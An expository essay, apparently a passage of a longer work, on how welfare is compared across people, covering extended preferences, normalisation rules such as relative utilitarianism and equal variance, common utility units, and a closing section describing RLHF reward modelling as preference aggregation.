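On either formula, you prefer the exciting life at thirty and the comfortable one at seventy. But as you age, the number for the comfortable life rises on the first formula and falls on the second. Both formulas describe the same preferences about comfort and excitement. Your age causes those preferences, but they are not about age, so neither change in the numbers can show whether you would rather be old.

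Harsanyi's universal formula has the same defect. It covers everyone by including the causes of their preferences, but it contains a separate ranking for each set of causes and no information about how to compare these rankings.

People also don't come to agree by thinking about where their preferences came from. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because academics have some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that he wouldn't care about this if he were an adviser, but he cares about it now. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Both can understand exactly what made them different and still disagree, which seems to refute the argument from shared causes.

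Broome considers another argument for agreement. If you took on all of Rosa's characteristics, nothing of you would be left, so her life would be exactly as good for you as it is for her. That can't depend on who is imagining it. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, everyone should have the same preference between being Rosa and being Tomas.

Broome accepts all of this except the assumption that people's preferences between such lives match which life is better. Rosa can't be better off than Tomas merely because Broome would rather be her. If the preference is only evidence of who is better off, well-informed people with different values may still disagree without being irrational. He concludes that we can compare people's welfare, but that we have to base the comparison on something other than preferences.

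### Can Makena prefer to be Laurence?

One might doubt that these preferences make sense. Makena and Laurence are different people, so if wanting to be Laurence means wanting the two of them to be the same person, it is a wish for something obviously impossible.

Greaves and Lederman reply that we already have to distinguish thoughts about oneself from thoughts about the person one happens to be. In an example they borrow from the philosopher David Lewis, a madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume, but he is deluded about which person he is. If he can believe that he is Hume, he can also want to be Hume.

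Makena can prefer being Laurence without wanting Makena and Laurence to be one person. In Greaves and Lederman's model, she ranks pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a person in it whose position she would occupy. She doesn't have to forget who she is, because people can prefer things they know to be false. For example, someone who knows she will never recover from an illness can still prefer to be well.

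Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, doubts that preferences between being one person and being another are a good guide to welfare. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing the lives of Cleopatra and Shakespeare. As long as Sue knows who she is, she can only think of being Cleopatra as a kind of fiction, and people like things in fiction that they wouldn't want in life. She might prefer the story of an addict who dies at fifty, just after resolving to quit, to that of a contented accountant who lives to eighty. If we ask her to forget who she is, she loses information she needs to form a well-informed preference.

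Adler also points out that an observer who cares equally about everyone may not mind whether they are the person with $20,000 or the person with $100,000 in the same society, even though the richer person is better off, other things being equal.

Greaves and Lederman seem right that extended preferences are coherent. They count only self-interested preferences, which would exclude a preference for drama or for impartiality. But we already need some idea of what welfare is to decide which preferences to exclude.

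Adler himself proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. To compare two possible lives for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. She can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare them she has to judge directly who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this abandons the project of basing comparisons on preferences, since a judgement about welfare is a belief. Adler admits that his account explains welfare by people's judgements about welfare, but compares this to saying that red things are those that look red to normal observers. The analogy would be more convincing if people agreed about whose life is better as much as they agree about what is red. Gandjour adds that Harsanyi's and Adler's methods can at most rank lives, and can't compare how strong people's preferences are.

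### Three ways to fail

Even if extended preferences make sense, Greaves and Lederman argue that preference theorists can use them to compare people only by accepting a serious drawback. They adapt an example of Broome's about Olga, who values understanding more than money and wants to work at a university, and Neil, who values money more and wants to work at a bank. Olga thinks so little of banking that she would rather be Neil at a university, with his preferences frustrated, than Neil at a bank. Neil would rather be Olga at a bank than Olga at a university.

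Suppose now that the bank job open to Olga is better than Neil's in every respect, while the university job open to Neil is better than Olga's in every respect. Everyone would then rather be Olga at a bank than Neil at a bank, and Neil at a university than Olga at a university.

| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| Olga at a university is better off than Olga at a bank | She prefers it |
| Olga at a bank is better off than Neil at a bank | Everyone would rather be her |
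| Neil at a bank is better off than Neil at a university | He prefers it |
| Neil at a university is better off than Olga at a university | Everyone would rather be him |

The last line leads back to the first, forming a circle similar to the one we found when we tried to respect people's preferences while also treating anyone with more of everything as better off.

We could break this circle by overriding someone's preference about their own life, for instance by denying that the bank is better for Neil. But we turned to extended preferences so that we could judge welfare by people's own preferences. We could also ignore what everyone prefers, but those preferences were supposed to be the basis for comparing people.

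Harsanyi would have avoided the circle by requiring everyone to rank Neil's possible lives as Neil does. He defended this as respect for Neil's own preferences, but a person can respect a preference without sharing it. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Quinn is happy to let Petra order the meat she prefers. Yet he would rather be Petra eating fish than Petra eating meat, even if he had her tastes.

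A preference theorist could try to justify Harsanyi's requirement by saying that fully informed, rational people never disagree with the facts about welfare. If the bank is better for Neil, a rational Olga will accept that it is. But this also applies to comparisons between people. If Olga and Neil are both rational and each would rather have their own life, neither life can be better than the other, and they can't be equally good either. That might be acceptable for these two, but if a single rational person in a country thought education was harmful, we could no longer say that one person was better off than another because of their education. The same would be true of health and pleasure, so we could compare hardly anyone.

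To avoid this, we could require rational people's preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly, so they would all have the same preferences. At least one of Olga and Neil would then be irrational. To find out which, we would have to know whose life is better, but on this theory a life is better if rational people prefer it. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those whose mathematical beliefs are true. They advise preference theorists to look for comparisons instead in the structure of each person's ordinary ranking or in basic facts about how strongly people want things.

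### Combining different rankings

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, explain why the lack of comparisons is hard to fix. It might seem easier to fix than the other two problems, since we don't usually need everyone to agree before we reach a conclusion. They begin with what Adler calls the Pooling Rule, under which one person counts as at least as well off as another only if everyone ranks being the first at least as high as being the second. We would like to say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, but this rule doesn't let us if even one rational person would rather be the slave.

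A less demanding rule might avoid giving each person this veto. But Greaves and Lederman prove a relative of Arrow's theorem about any rule that meets four conditions:

- If everyone strictly prefers being one person to being another, the first is better off.
- The ranking of two lives depends only on how people rank those two.
- If one life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
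- The rule treats everyone alike.

If such a rule can also handle a reasonably wide variety of preferences, it gives everyone a veto over a large set of comparisons. Information from people's gambles doesn't help as long as the second condition holds.

Greaves and Lederman therefore recommend dropping the second condition. The Borda count drops it, but if we are willing to give lives points for their places in rankings, we could use people's ordinary rankings and would not need extended preferences. Adler, however, finds the condition plausible. He suggests that if facts about welfare are just facts about what well-informed people agree on, there may be no fact where they disagree. This is consistent, but it implies that if even one well-informed person would rather be the slave, there might be no fact about whether the slave is worse off.

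### Adler's rescaled utilities

In a later version of the approach, Adler starts from each person's own preferences between gambles and leaves the comparison between people to whoever is evaluating a policy. As Adler and Decancq explain, the evaluator has to follow two principles. One is to rank gambles over a person's possible lives as that person would. The other is to be neutral about risks to welfare, so that an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of welfare is neither better nor worse than no change. It follows that

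welfare = *s* × utility + *t*

where utility is the person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and *s* is greater than zero. The evaluator chooses *s* and *t* for each set of preferences, and both principles leave that choice open.

Adler and Decancq illustrate this with two sets of preferences and three combinations of income, health and so on. We can give one set of preferences to Ines and the other to Karl. Ines's number comes first in each cell.

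| | Original utilities | Ines's × 50 | Karl's + 10 | Ines's + 3, Karl's × 100 − 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 1, 1 | 50, 1 | 1, 11 | 4, 1 |
| Situation B | 3, 5 | 150, 5 | 3, 15 | 6, 401 |
| Situation C | 5, 4 | 250, 4 | 5, 14 | 8, 301 |

Ines always ranks C first and Karl always ranks B first. But if we multiply Ines's utilities by 50, she is better off than Karl in every situation, and she gains 100 from a move from A to B while he gains 4. If we instead leave hers unchanged and add 10 to Karl's, he is better off in every situation, and he gains 4 from the same move while she gains 2. In the last column, Ines is better off in situation A and Karl is better off in the other two.

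Adler suggests fixing the scales with two situations, one high and one low, in each of which we judge everyone to be equally well off whatever their preferences. Suppose that A is the low situation, and that the high one has a utility of 9 for Ines and 6 for Karl. If we set welfare at 0 in the low situation and 100 in the high one, their welfare in situation B is

- Ines: 100 × (3 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 25
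- Karl: 100 × (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 80

If another evaluator chose a high situation with a utility of 9 for Ines and 21 for Karl, his welfare in B would be only 20, and Ines would be better off.

Choosing these two situations is an ethical judgement, much like choosing full health as the reference for equivalent income. The low situation is easier to defend, since starvation and constant pain are terrible for nearly everyone. People disagree much more about the best life, and Olga and Neil might each deny that the other's favourite is as good for them.

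### Should attitudes to risk count?

Ines considers office work as good as an 80% chance of teaching and a 20% chance of night shifts. Suppose Karl ranks the three jobs in the same order but considers office work only as good as a 40% chance of teaching and a 60% chance of night shifts. If we use teaching as the high situation and night shifts as the low one, office work gives Ines a welfare of 80 and Karl a welfare of 40.

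Adler's method would rate Karl as much worse off than his colleague even if their circumstances were identical. That would be reasonable if he disliked office work more than she did, but odd if he were simply more willing to take risks. His choices between gambles don't show which explanation is right. Equivalent income ignores attitudes to risk, so it treats two people as equally well off if they have the same circumstances and rank outcomes the same way.

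Adler has a serious argument for his method. Suppose we assume that Ines and Karl are equally well off in each of the three jobs, and offer each of them a gamble with a 60% chance of teaching and a 40% chance of night shifts. Ines would rather keep the office job, while Karl would rather gamble. If we respect their preferences, the gamble is worse than office work for her and better for him. But it gives both the same chances of the same levels of welfare, so it should be equally good for both. Adler avoids the contradiction by denying that they are equally well off in every job.

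We could instead deny that the gamble must be equally good for both. Perhaps how good a gamble is for someone depends on their attitude to risk as well as on what they might get. Adler himself mentions, in criticising Harsanyi, that observers might be cautious about risking welfare, in which case differences in their utilities wouldn't match differences in welfare. Supporters of equivalent income argue that attitudes to risk shouldn't matter when we compare lives without uncertainty. Their argument seems more convincing for Ines and Karl, who already have their jobs, than for people still deciding which risks to take.

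The disagreement may not always matter much in practice. Adler and Decancq report that, in data on about 20,000 people in Germany, a measure based on attitudes to risk and one based on equivalent income produced rankings more similar to each other than to rankings by income, an objective index or subjective well-being. But in a study of social progress in Russia between 1995 and 2005, the two kinds of measure differed substantially in some respects.

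### Settling for rough comparisons

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, begins with an easier case. If Zara is healthy, safe and comfortable while Juan is dying of a haemorrhagic fever, hardly anyone will doubt that she is better off, whatever their theory of welfare. If the two lived in similar conditions, we might be unable to tell who was better off.

Pivato therefore allows a ranking of people to leave some comparisons undecided. The ranking must match each person's judgement of which physical conditions are better for someone with their own mind. It must also allow some comparisons between any two people. Whatever condition one of them is in, there must be a condition that would leave the other at least as well off and one that would leave the other no better off.

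In one version of the model, people's utilities have the same unit but may have different zeros. Suppose we know only that Ines's and Karl's zeros are at most 3 units apart. If her utility is 10 and his is 6, she is better off, because the gap of 4 is larger than the margin of error. If his is 8, we can't rank them. Pivato lets the margin of error be smaller for people who are more alike psychologically, so we can make finer comparisons between them.

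Pivato supports the claim that people can make such comparisons by pointing to how they plan their own lives. Someone deciding whether to get an education or have therapy has to compare possible future selves, who may want different things. People also compare their present and past selves, as when someone says they enjoy playing the piano more now than they did as a teenager. This is some evidence that people can make these comparisons, but former colostomy patients may misremember even their own experience, and Rosa has no experience of being Tomas to remember.

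A partial ranking could also come from a jury. Each juror ranks everyone completely while respecting people's preferences about their own lives, and we keep only the comparisons on which all the jurors agree. (A majority isn't enough, because majority preferences can be cyclic.) A very large jury would leave almost everyone unranked, as the Pooling Rule does. But Pivato treats it as an objective fact that Zara is better off than Juan, so we could regard a juror who disagreed as mistaken. To choose good jurors, we would then need a view of welfare that doesn't come from the jurors' preferences, which brings us close to Broome's conclusion.

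The gaps may mean only that we don't know whether Rosa or Tomas is better off, in which case more evidence could help. Or there may be no fact about which of them is better off, just as in the theory of relativity there may be no fact about which of two distant events happened first.

Pivato notes that rough comparisons are enough to decide many public questions, such as whether to provide disaster relief, move wealth from the extremely rich to the destitute, or quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly disease. They are less useful to a health service that can treat either Rosa or Tomas, but not both. If one juror would rather be Rosa and another would rather be Tomas, the service needs some other basis for choosing whom to treat.

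## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

If jurors can't agree on whether they would rather be Rosa or Tomas, a health service could try adding up its patients' own preferences instead. It would need a normalisation, a rule that fixes the zero and unit of each person's utility scale. If it followed Greaves and Lederman's advice to look within each person's own ranking, it might score each option by how far it lies from that person's worst option towards their best.

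### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities, from 1955, starts from three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions.
- Society's preferences between gambles meet them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

It follows that

social utility = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*

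where each *u* is one person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, each *w* is that person's weight, and *c* is a constant. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a version in which all the weights are positive. It also requires society to prefer a gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes.

A small case shows why the utilities have to be added. Suppose a town can build a clinic for Ines, a workshop for Karl, both or neither. Each of them gets a utility of 1 from their own project and 0 without it. If the town tosses a coin between building both and building neither, each has an expected utility of 0.5. If it tosses a coin between building only the clinic and building only the workshop, each again has 0.5. Both people are indifferent between the two coin tosses, so society must be too. If we set the social value of building neither at 0, then

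value of both = value of clinic + value of workshop

The clinic and the workshop need not be equally valuable. Society could value the clinic at 1 and the workshop at 3, or the reverse.

Someone who cares about equal outcomes could reject the third assumption. Tossing a coin between doing both projects and doing neither always leaves Ines and Karl equal, while the other toss always leaves one ahead, so this person might prefer the first toss even though Ines and Karl don't. Sen and Weymark's doubts about Bernoulli's hypothesis apply here too. If Ines's welfare were the square of her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, she would make the same choices, but a weighted sum of the utilities would no longer be a weighted sum of welfare.

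Even if we accept the theorem, we still have to choose the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that a planner could give almost no weight to people with bad taste, or extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. Tripling Karl's weight has the same effect as tripling the numbers on his scale, so if we give everyone a weight of 1, the choice of scales determines how much each person counts.

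### Two ways to set the scales

The 0 to 1 rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Everything else falls in between:

(utility − worst) / (best − worst)

Relative utilitarianism is the view that society should maximise the sum of people's utilities after each person's are scaled to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. A rival rule gives everyone's utilities the same variance (the average squared distance from the person's mean). It does this by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

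Suppose the town has four possible uses for an empty plot, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, and only Ines, Karl and Omar care which it chooses. The table starts with their utilities on the 0 to 1 scale.

| | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Karl | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Omar | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0.354 |
| Total, 0 to 1 rule | 1.50 | **1.55** | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
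| Total, equal variance | **3.72** | 3.55 | 2.82 | 2.00 | |

With the 0 to 1 rule, *y* wins. With equal variance, the totals for the two leading options are

- *x*: 1/0.433 + 0/0.5 + 0.5/0.354 ≈ 3.72
- *y*: 0/0.433 + 1/0.5 + 0.55/0.354 ≈ 3.55

so *x* wins. Omar barely cares which of these two the town picks, so the result depends mostly on Ines and Karl. Karl's utilities are more spread out than hers, so dividing by the standard deviation makes his loss from *x* smaller than her gain. With a large enough weight for Omar, *z* would win. But *w* can't win with any positive weights, because *y* is better for Omar and just as good for the other two.

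### When another option changes the result

Now suppose somebody proposes *v*, a rubbish tip beside Karl's house. Ines gives it 0, like everything except *x*, and Omar gives it 0, like *w*. Karl gives it −1, so for him it is as far below *x* as *x* is below *y*. Nobody prefers *v* to any other option. But the 0 to 1 rule now has to rescale Karl's utilities from a range of −1 to 1, which raises *x* and *z* to 0.5 for him and leaves *y* and *w* at 1. The total for *x* rises to 2.00 while *y* stays at 1.55, so *x* wins. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed in 1951 that options nobody wants can have this effect.

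A stranger problem with equal variance is that listing the same option twice can change the result. If the planners list *x* once with a green fence and once with a blue one, and nobody cares about the colour, everyone's standard deviation changes, and *y* then beats *x* by 3.78 to 3.62. The copy makes no difference under the 0 to 1 rule, because it doesn't change anyone's best or worst option.

Whoever draws up the list can exploit this. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Welfarist Control Design* that people can also change the ranking of two outcomes just by changing how they evaluate a third.

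Still, other options can provide information we need. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example by the economist David Pearce about five children. Under *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, each child's scale runs from one to the other, both normalisations are majority votes, and *x* wins by 4 to 1. But suppose we add an outcome for each of the other four children in which that child dies instead. The extra toy then takes up perhaps a thousandth of each of their scales, and *y* wins by about 5 to 4.

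It matters whether we set each person's scale using only the options in the current decision (a narrow normalisation) or a much wider set (a broad one). Over several decisions, narrow rules can produce cycles, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, as majority voting can. Broad rules avoid this, and they allow a decision to matter more to one person than to another. But they are hard to apply, because we rarely know where the current options fall among everything a person could face.

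### Axioms for the 0 to 1 rule

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) defend the 0 to 1 rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* by weakening the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. They mainly change the condition that society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, explains what is wrong with Arrow's condition. Suppose Ines gives *f* a utility of 1 and *g* a utility of 0, Karl does the reverse, and both give *h* the same number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.01, *h* is almost as bad for each of them as their worst option, and if it is 0.99, *h* is almost as good as their best. Each person ranks the options in the same order either way, so Arrow's condition makes society rank *h* the same in both cases.

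Dhillon and Mertens replace this with independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as some gamble between the others. If Ines and Karl both give *h* a utility of 0.5, for instance, it is redundant because both find a coin toss between *f* and *g* just as good. Society's ranking of the remaining options must not depend on where people place the redundant ones. Dhillon and Mertens also require society to treat everyone alike, respond positively to people's preferences in a weak sense, and not change its ranking abruptly when preferences change slightly. Relative utilitarianism is the only method that meets all their conditions.

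Börgers and Choo give a simpler derivation. They ask how large a chance of Karl's best option, in place of his worst, a planner would give up to improve Ines's chance of her best option by one percentage point. They then impose three requirements on this exchange rate, in addition to respect for unanimous preferences:

- It depends only on the preferences of the two people involved, which rules out special protection for people with unusual preferences.
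- It stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. With the previous requirement, this rules out giving someone less weight for having bad taste.
- It treats everyone alike.

The exchange rate must then be one for one, which is the 0 to 1 rule. Their proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They don't find this unreasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States.

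These results are a good defence of the rule for a planner who knows only people's preferences. But if Karl cares far more than Ines about everything, his choices between gambles won't show it, and the rule will treat the two as if they cared equally.

### Equal variance and equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that a normalisation should give everyone an equal say. They mostly discuss how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

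They object that the 0 to 1 rule favours anyone who sorts options into very good and very bad. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives a 1% chance to a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could lie to save her family. If both theories are scaled from 0 to 1, lying is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she must tell the truth.

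In the town example, Karl sorts options this way. If we square the difference between a person's utilities for each pair of the four options, using the 0 to 1 scale, and average the results, we get 0.67 for Karl, 0.50 for Ines and 0.33 for Omar. By this measure, Karl has twice as much at stake as Omar in a typical choice. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation makes the three averages equal.

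If we equalise the average plain difference instead of the average squared difference, *x* still wins, by 2.98 to 2.58, but the two rules won't always pick the same winner, so we need a reason to square. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues develop two formal versions of equal say. They show that variance can be derived from reasonable assumptions under both, whereas the 0 to 1 rule works only under one and the average plain difference only under the other. Even so, they recommend equal variance only tentatively. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a researcher who worked with them on the problem writes that they found no clearly best normalisation.

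They prefer a broad version, which sets each scale using all the options a person might face. To calculate a variance, they have to weight these options, and they propose using the probabilities in a person's most basic starting beliefs. This could deal with the duplicate of *x*, since the green and blue versions can share the probability that *x* had on its own. But people start from different beliefs, so to compare them we would have to choose one set of probabilities for everyone.

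### Hausman's argument

Hausman thinks the 0 to 1 rule is the only way to compare how far people's preferences are satisfied, and that this is a reason to reject preference theories of welfare. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he argues roughly as follows:

1. If welfare is preference satisfaction, we can compare people's welfare only with the 0 to 1 rule.
2. The rule gives morally unacceptable results.
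3. A theory of welfare that allows no acceptable comparisons between people is untenable.

His case for the first premise begins with rankings that carry no information about distances. From such a ranking, we can tell only whether someone is at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. Counting the options above and below someone's position doesn't help, because we can divide options as finely as we like, and there are infinitely many gambles on either side.

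Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities measure the relative distances between a person's options, but they help us compare people only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom. If it does, someone at the bottom has none of their preferences satisfied. We would need some idea of welfare besides preference satisfaction to claim that Ines is worse off at the bottom of her scale than Karl is at the bottom of his. The same is true at the top, so everyone's scale must run from 0 to 1.

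Hausman's scale covers everything a person has thought of, not just the options in one decision. Suppose Ines and Karl lead the same life, but Karl can imagine far better ones. Their life might score 0.9 for her and only 0.3 for him, so he would be judged much worse off because of his imagination. Hausman accepts that this is awkward, but blames the preference theory rather than the method of comparison. He thinks the rule remains implausible even if we count only informed and rational preferences.

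Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that the first premise is clearly false, since equal variance is another way to compare strengths of preference. This seems to dismiss the premise too quickly. If we set each person's mean at 0 and divide by their standard deviation, Ines scores −0.58 at the bottom of her scale and Omar −1.45 at the bottom of his. Hausman can fairly ask what this difference consists of if neither has any preference satisfied.

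A better reply is that some people may want things more strongly than others do. If so, someone with strong wants could be worse off than someone with mild wants when neither gets anything they want. The preference theorist would then have to explain what makes one person's want stronger than another's, since choices between gambles can't show it.

Weintraub (1996) argues that Hausman's case for the first premise fails. She adds that the third premise, if right, can be used against other plausible theories of what is good for people. Hedonists, for example, also need to compare people, and as we have seen, people's feelings are hard to compare. Hausman's argument is therefore a stronger objection to treating welfare as a position in a ranking than to using preferences as evidence of welfare, though he also doubts that preference satisfaction can be measured easily enough to be good evidence.

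### Influence or welfare?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three reasons for normalising. We might believe that the best option for each person is equally good for them, and the worst equally bad. We might doubt this but think it unfair for someone with enormously strong preferences, a "utility monster", to decide everything. Or we might believe there is no fact about how different people's utilities compare, but still want a fair way to reach a decision.

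Karni and Weymark openly choose on ethical grounds to measure the strength of each person's preferences on the 0 to 1 scale. If two people disagree with equal strength and nobody else cares, they require society to be indifferent. This requirement, together with Harsanyi's assumptions, yields the 0 to 1 rule. They acknowledge that the rule treats people as having the same capacity for welfare even if they don't. Like Robbins, they regard this as an ethical assumption.

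Normalising is an attractive way to share influence. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that it stops people from dominating a decision by reporting huge numbers. They can still lie about the options between their best and worst. In the town example, *x* wins under equal variance, though Omar slightly prefers *y*. If he claims that *x* is as bad for him as *w*, and *y* as good as *z*, then *y* wins by 4.00 to 2.31.

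The results can differ greatly from those of adding up money. Peitler and Schlag describe a firm that charges students $20 and adults $35 for the same product, and would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total | Students, 0 to 1 | Adults, 0 to 1 | Total |
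|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Here 1 means getting the product at cost and 0 means being priced out of the market. The single price is better in dollars, but separate prices are better under the 0 to 1 rule if there are as many students as adults. If students made up less than about 29% of the buyers, the single price would be better by both measures.

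The 0 to 1 rule gives students and adults equal weight, whether or not the product matters equally to them. An adult who would be only mildly disappointed to miss out gets the same scale as a student who needs the product for a course. The rule is more plausible as a measure of welfare when the scale covers whole lives, because the worst lives are terrible for nearly everyone. Even then, the ends of the scale are each person's own best and worst lives, whereas Adler uses high and low situations that an evaluator picks for everyone.

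### A common unit

The rules so far take a unit from each person's own ranking. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for one outside it. They start with a change to outcomes that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences, such as adding *t* pounds. Adding nothing must leave an outcome as it was, and adding 2 and then 3 must be the same as adding 5. They call such a family of changes a virtual commodity. People's utilities are comparable if there is one for which

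utility after adding *t* = utility before + *t*

for every person, every outcome and every possible *t*.

The simplest case is what economists call quasilinear utility. Suppose Ines and Karl care only about money, *m*, and daily hours of heating, *h*:

- Ines: *m* + 6√*h*
- Karl: *m* + 2√*h*

An extra £10 adds 10 to either person's utility, however much money and heating they already have. So we can read differences on both scales in pounds. Going from 4 to 9 hours of heating is worth £6 to Ines and £2 to Karl.

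If we normalised the value of the heating from 0 to 1 for each of them, we would lose this information. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one person values an item at $100 and another at $50. It seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, but if we ignore the scales, we have to treat their claims as equal.

A common unit of utility doesn't have to be a physical good. Under a mild technical condition, people's utilities share a unit if, at every outcome, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. No common unit exists if people are dividing a fixed sum and nobody can gain without someone else losing. When a common unit exists, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who compares only gains and losses, treats everyone alike and meets Arrow's other conditions must add up the utilities.

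For gambles, the unit can be a shift in probability. For example, the town could choose among the four uses of the plot by lottery. Each row of the table shows a shift in the chances of *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, in percentage points, and how much it adds to each person's expected utility on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Shift in *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* | Ines | Karl | Omar | Result with this shift as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
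| +2.2, +10, −4.4, −7.8 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | *y* beats *x*, 70.5 to 68.2 |
| +2, +10, −5, −7 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.015 | *x* beats *y*, 83.3 to 70.0 |

To use a shift as the unit, we divide each person's utilities by what the shift adds for that person. The shift in the top row adds the same amount for everyone, so it reproduces the 0 to 1 rule. The other shift differs only slightly and is equally valid as a unit by Caradonna and Raines's definition, but it reverses the result. Choosing the weights that Harsanyi left open therefore amounts to choosing between shifts like these. In Caradonna and Raines's example, people gamble for sums of money and agree on the best and worst prizes. The unit in relative utilitarianism is then a shift of probability from the smallest prize to the largest.

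The same idea applies to the Nash rule, which maximises the product of people's gains over the worst outcome. Suppose the worst outcome is winning nothing, and everyone gives it a utility of 0. If we double the chance of winning each of the other prizes, everyone's expected utility doubles, so the logarithm of each person's expected utility rises by log 2. The logarithms therefore share a unit, and maximising their sum is the same as maximising the product of the utilities.

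Summed von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule all add up comparable utilities, and differ only in the unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that, in a group with sufficiently varied preferences between gambles, every valid method is one of these or a mixture of them. This is an advance on Robbins's position because it greatly narrows the possible methods and shows exactly how they differ. But Caradonna and Raines don't claim that a unit adds the same amount of felt satisfaction for everyone.

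### What chooses the unit

Two valid units can lead to opposite conclusions. Peitler and Schlag prove this for consumer surplus, which depends on the good we measure it in. Suppose Ines always finds a loaf of bread as good as 3 bags of apples, while Karl always finds a bag of apples as good as 2 loaves. We can give Ines one loaf or Karl two bags of apples. Karl gains more if we measure in bread (4 loaves to Ines's 1), but Ines gains more if we measure in apples (3 bags to Karl's 2).

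| Unit | Ines's gain from a loaf | Karl's gain from two bags | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bag of apples | 3 | 2 | Ines |
| A loaf of bread | 1 | 4 | Karl |

Their preferences give no reason to favour either unit. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing among several available units requires "additional economic or normative considerations".

The choice affects policy too. Caradonna and Raines compare two small taxes that raise the same revenue from three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2. The households spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first good and the rest on the second. With money-metric utilities at fixed reference prices, the total loss is about 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so the planner should tax the second. Caradonna and Raines object that these utilities have no common unit. Their unit is instead a proportional increase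 in everything a household consumes, which makes the losses 0.65 and 0.88, so the planner should tax the first good. With this unit, a 1% gain counts the same for a rich household as for a poor one. Many people would accept that, but others would give the poor household's gain more weight, and Caradonna and Raines's theory can't be used to decide which view is right.

Counting just-noticeable differences in feeling would be another way to pick a unit, but only for someone who already thinks that feelings are what matters. No common unit, including this one, can show who is worse off.

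A health service with one treatment to give to Rosa or Tomas needs to compare only their gains. Rosa would pay 20 thousand to be cured and Tomas 3 thousand, so her gain is larger in money. It is also larger as a share of income, at 50% compared with 10%. But if the service uses a cure for their shared illness as its unit, each of them gains exactly one unit, and they differ only in how much they value money.

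## How AI training on stated preferences compares people

Developers who train one AI model for many users have to weigh one user's gain from an answer against another user's loss. The health service faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already produce fluent text. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure:

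1. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. The developer assumes a formula for these choices, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the chance that someone picks answer A over answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (utility of A − utility of B))).
3. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The best scores are those that make the observed choices most likely under the formula.
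4. The developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The parameter *β* describes how consistently people choose the answer that is better for them. If one answer is better for someone by 0.1, they pick it 62% of the time when *β* is 5 and 99% when *β* is 50. When *β* is 0, they choose at random.

Step 3 produces a single score for each answer, as if everyone had the same utilities and disagreed only because of noise. Halpern and colleagues report that this works well on tasks where people largely agree. When people want different things, fitting the scores is effectively a vote.

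### Ranking answers by average win rate

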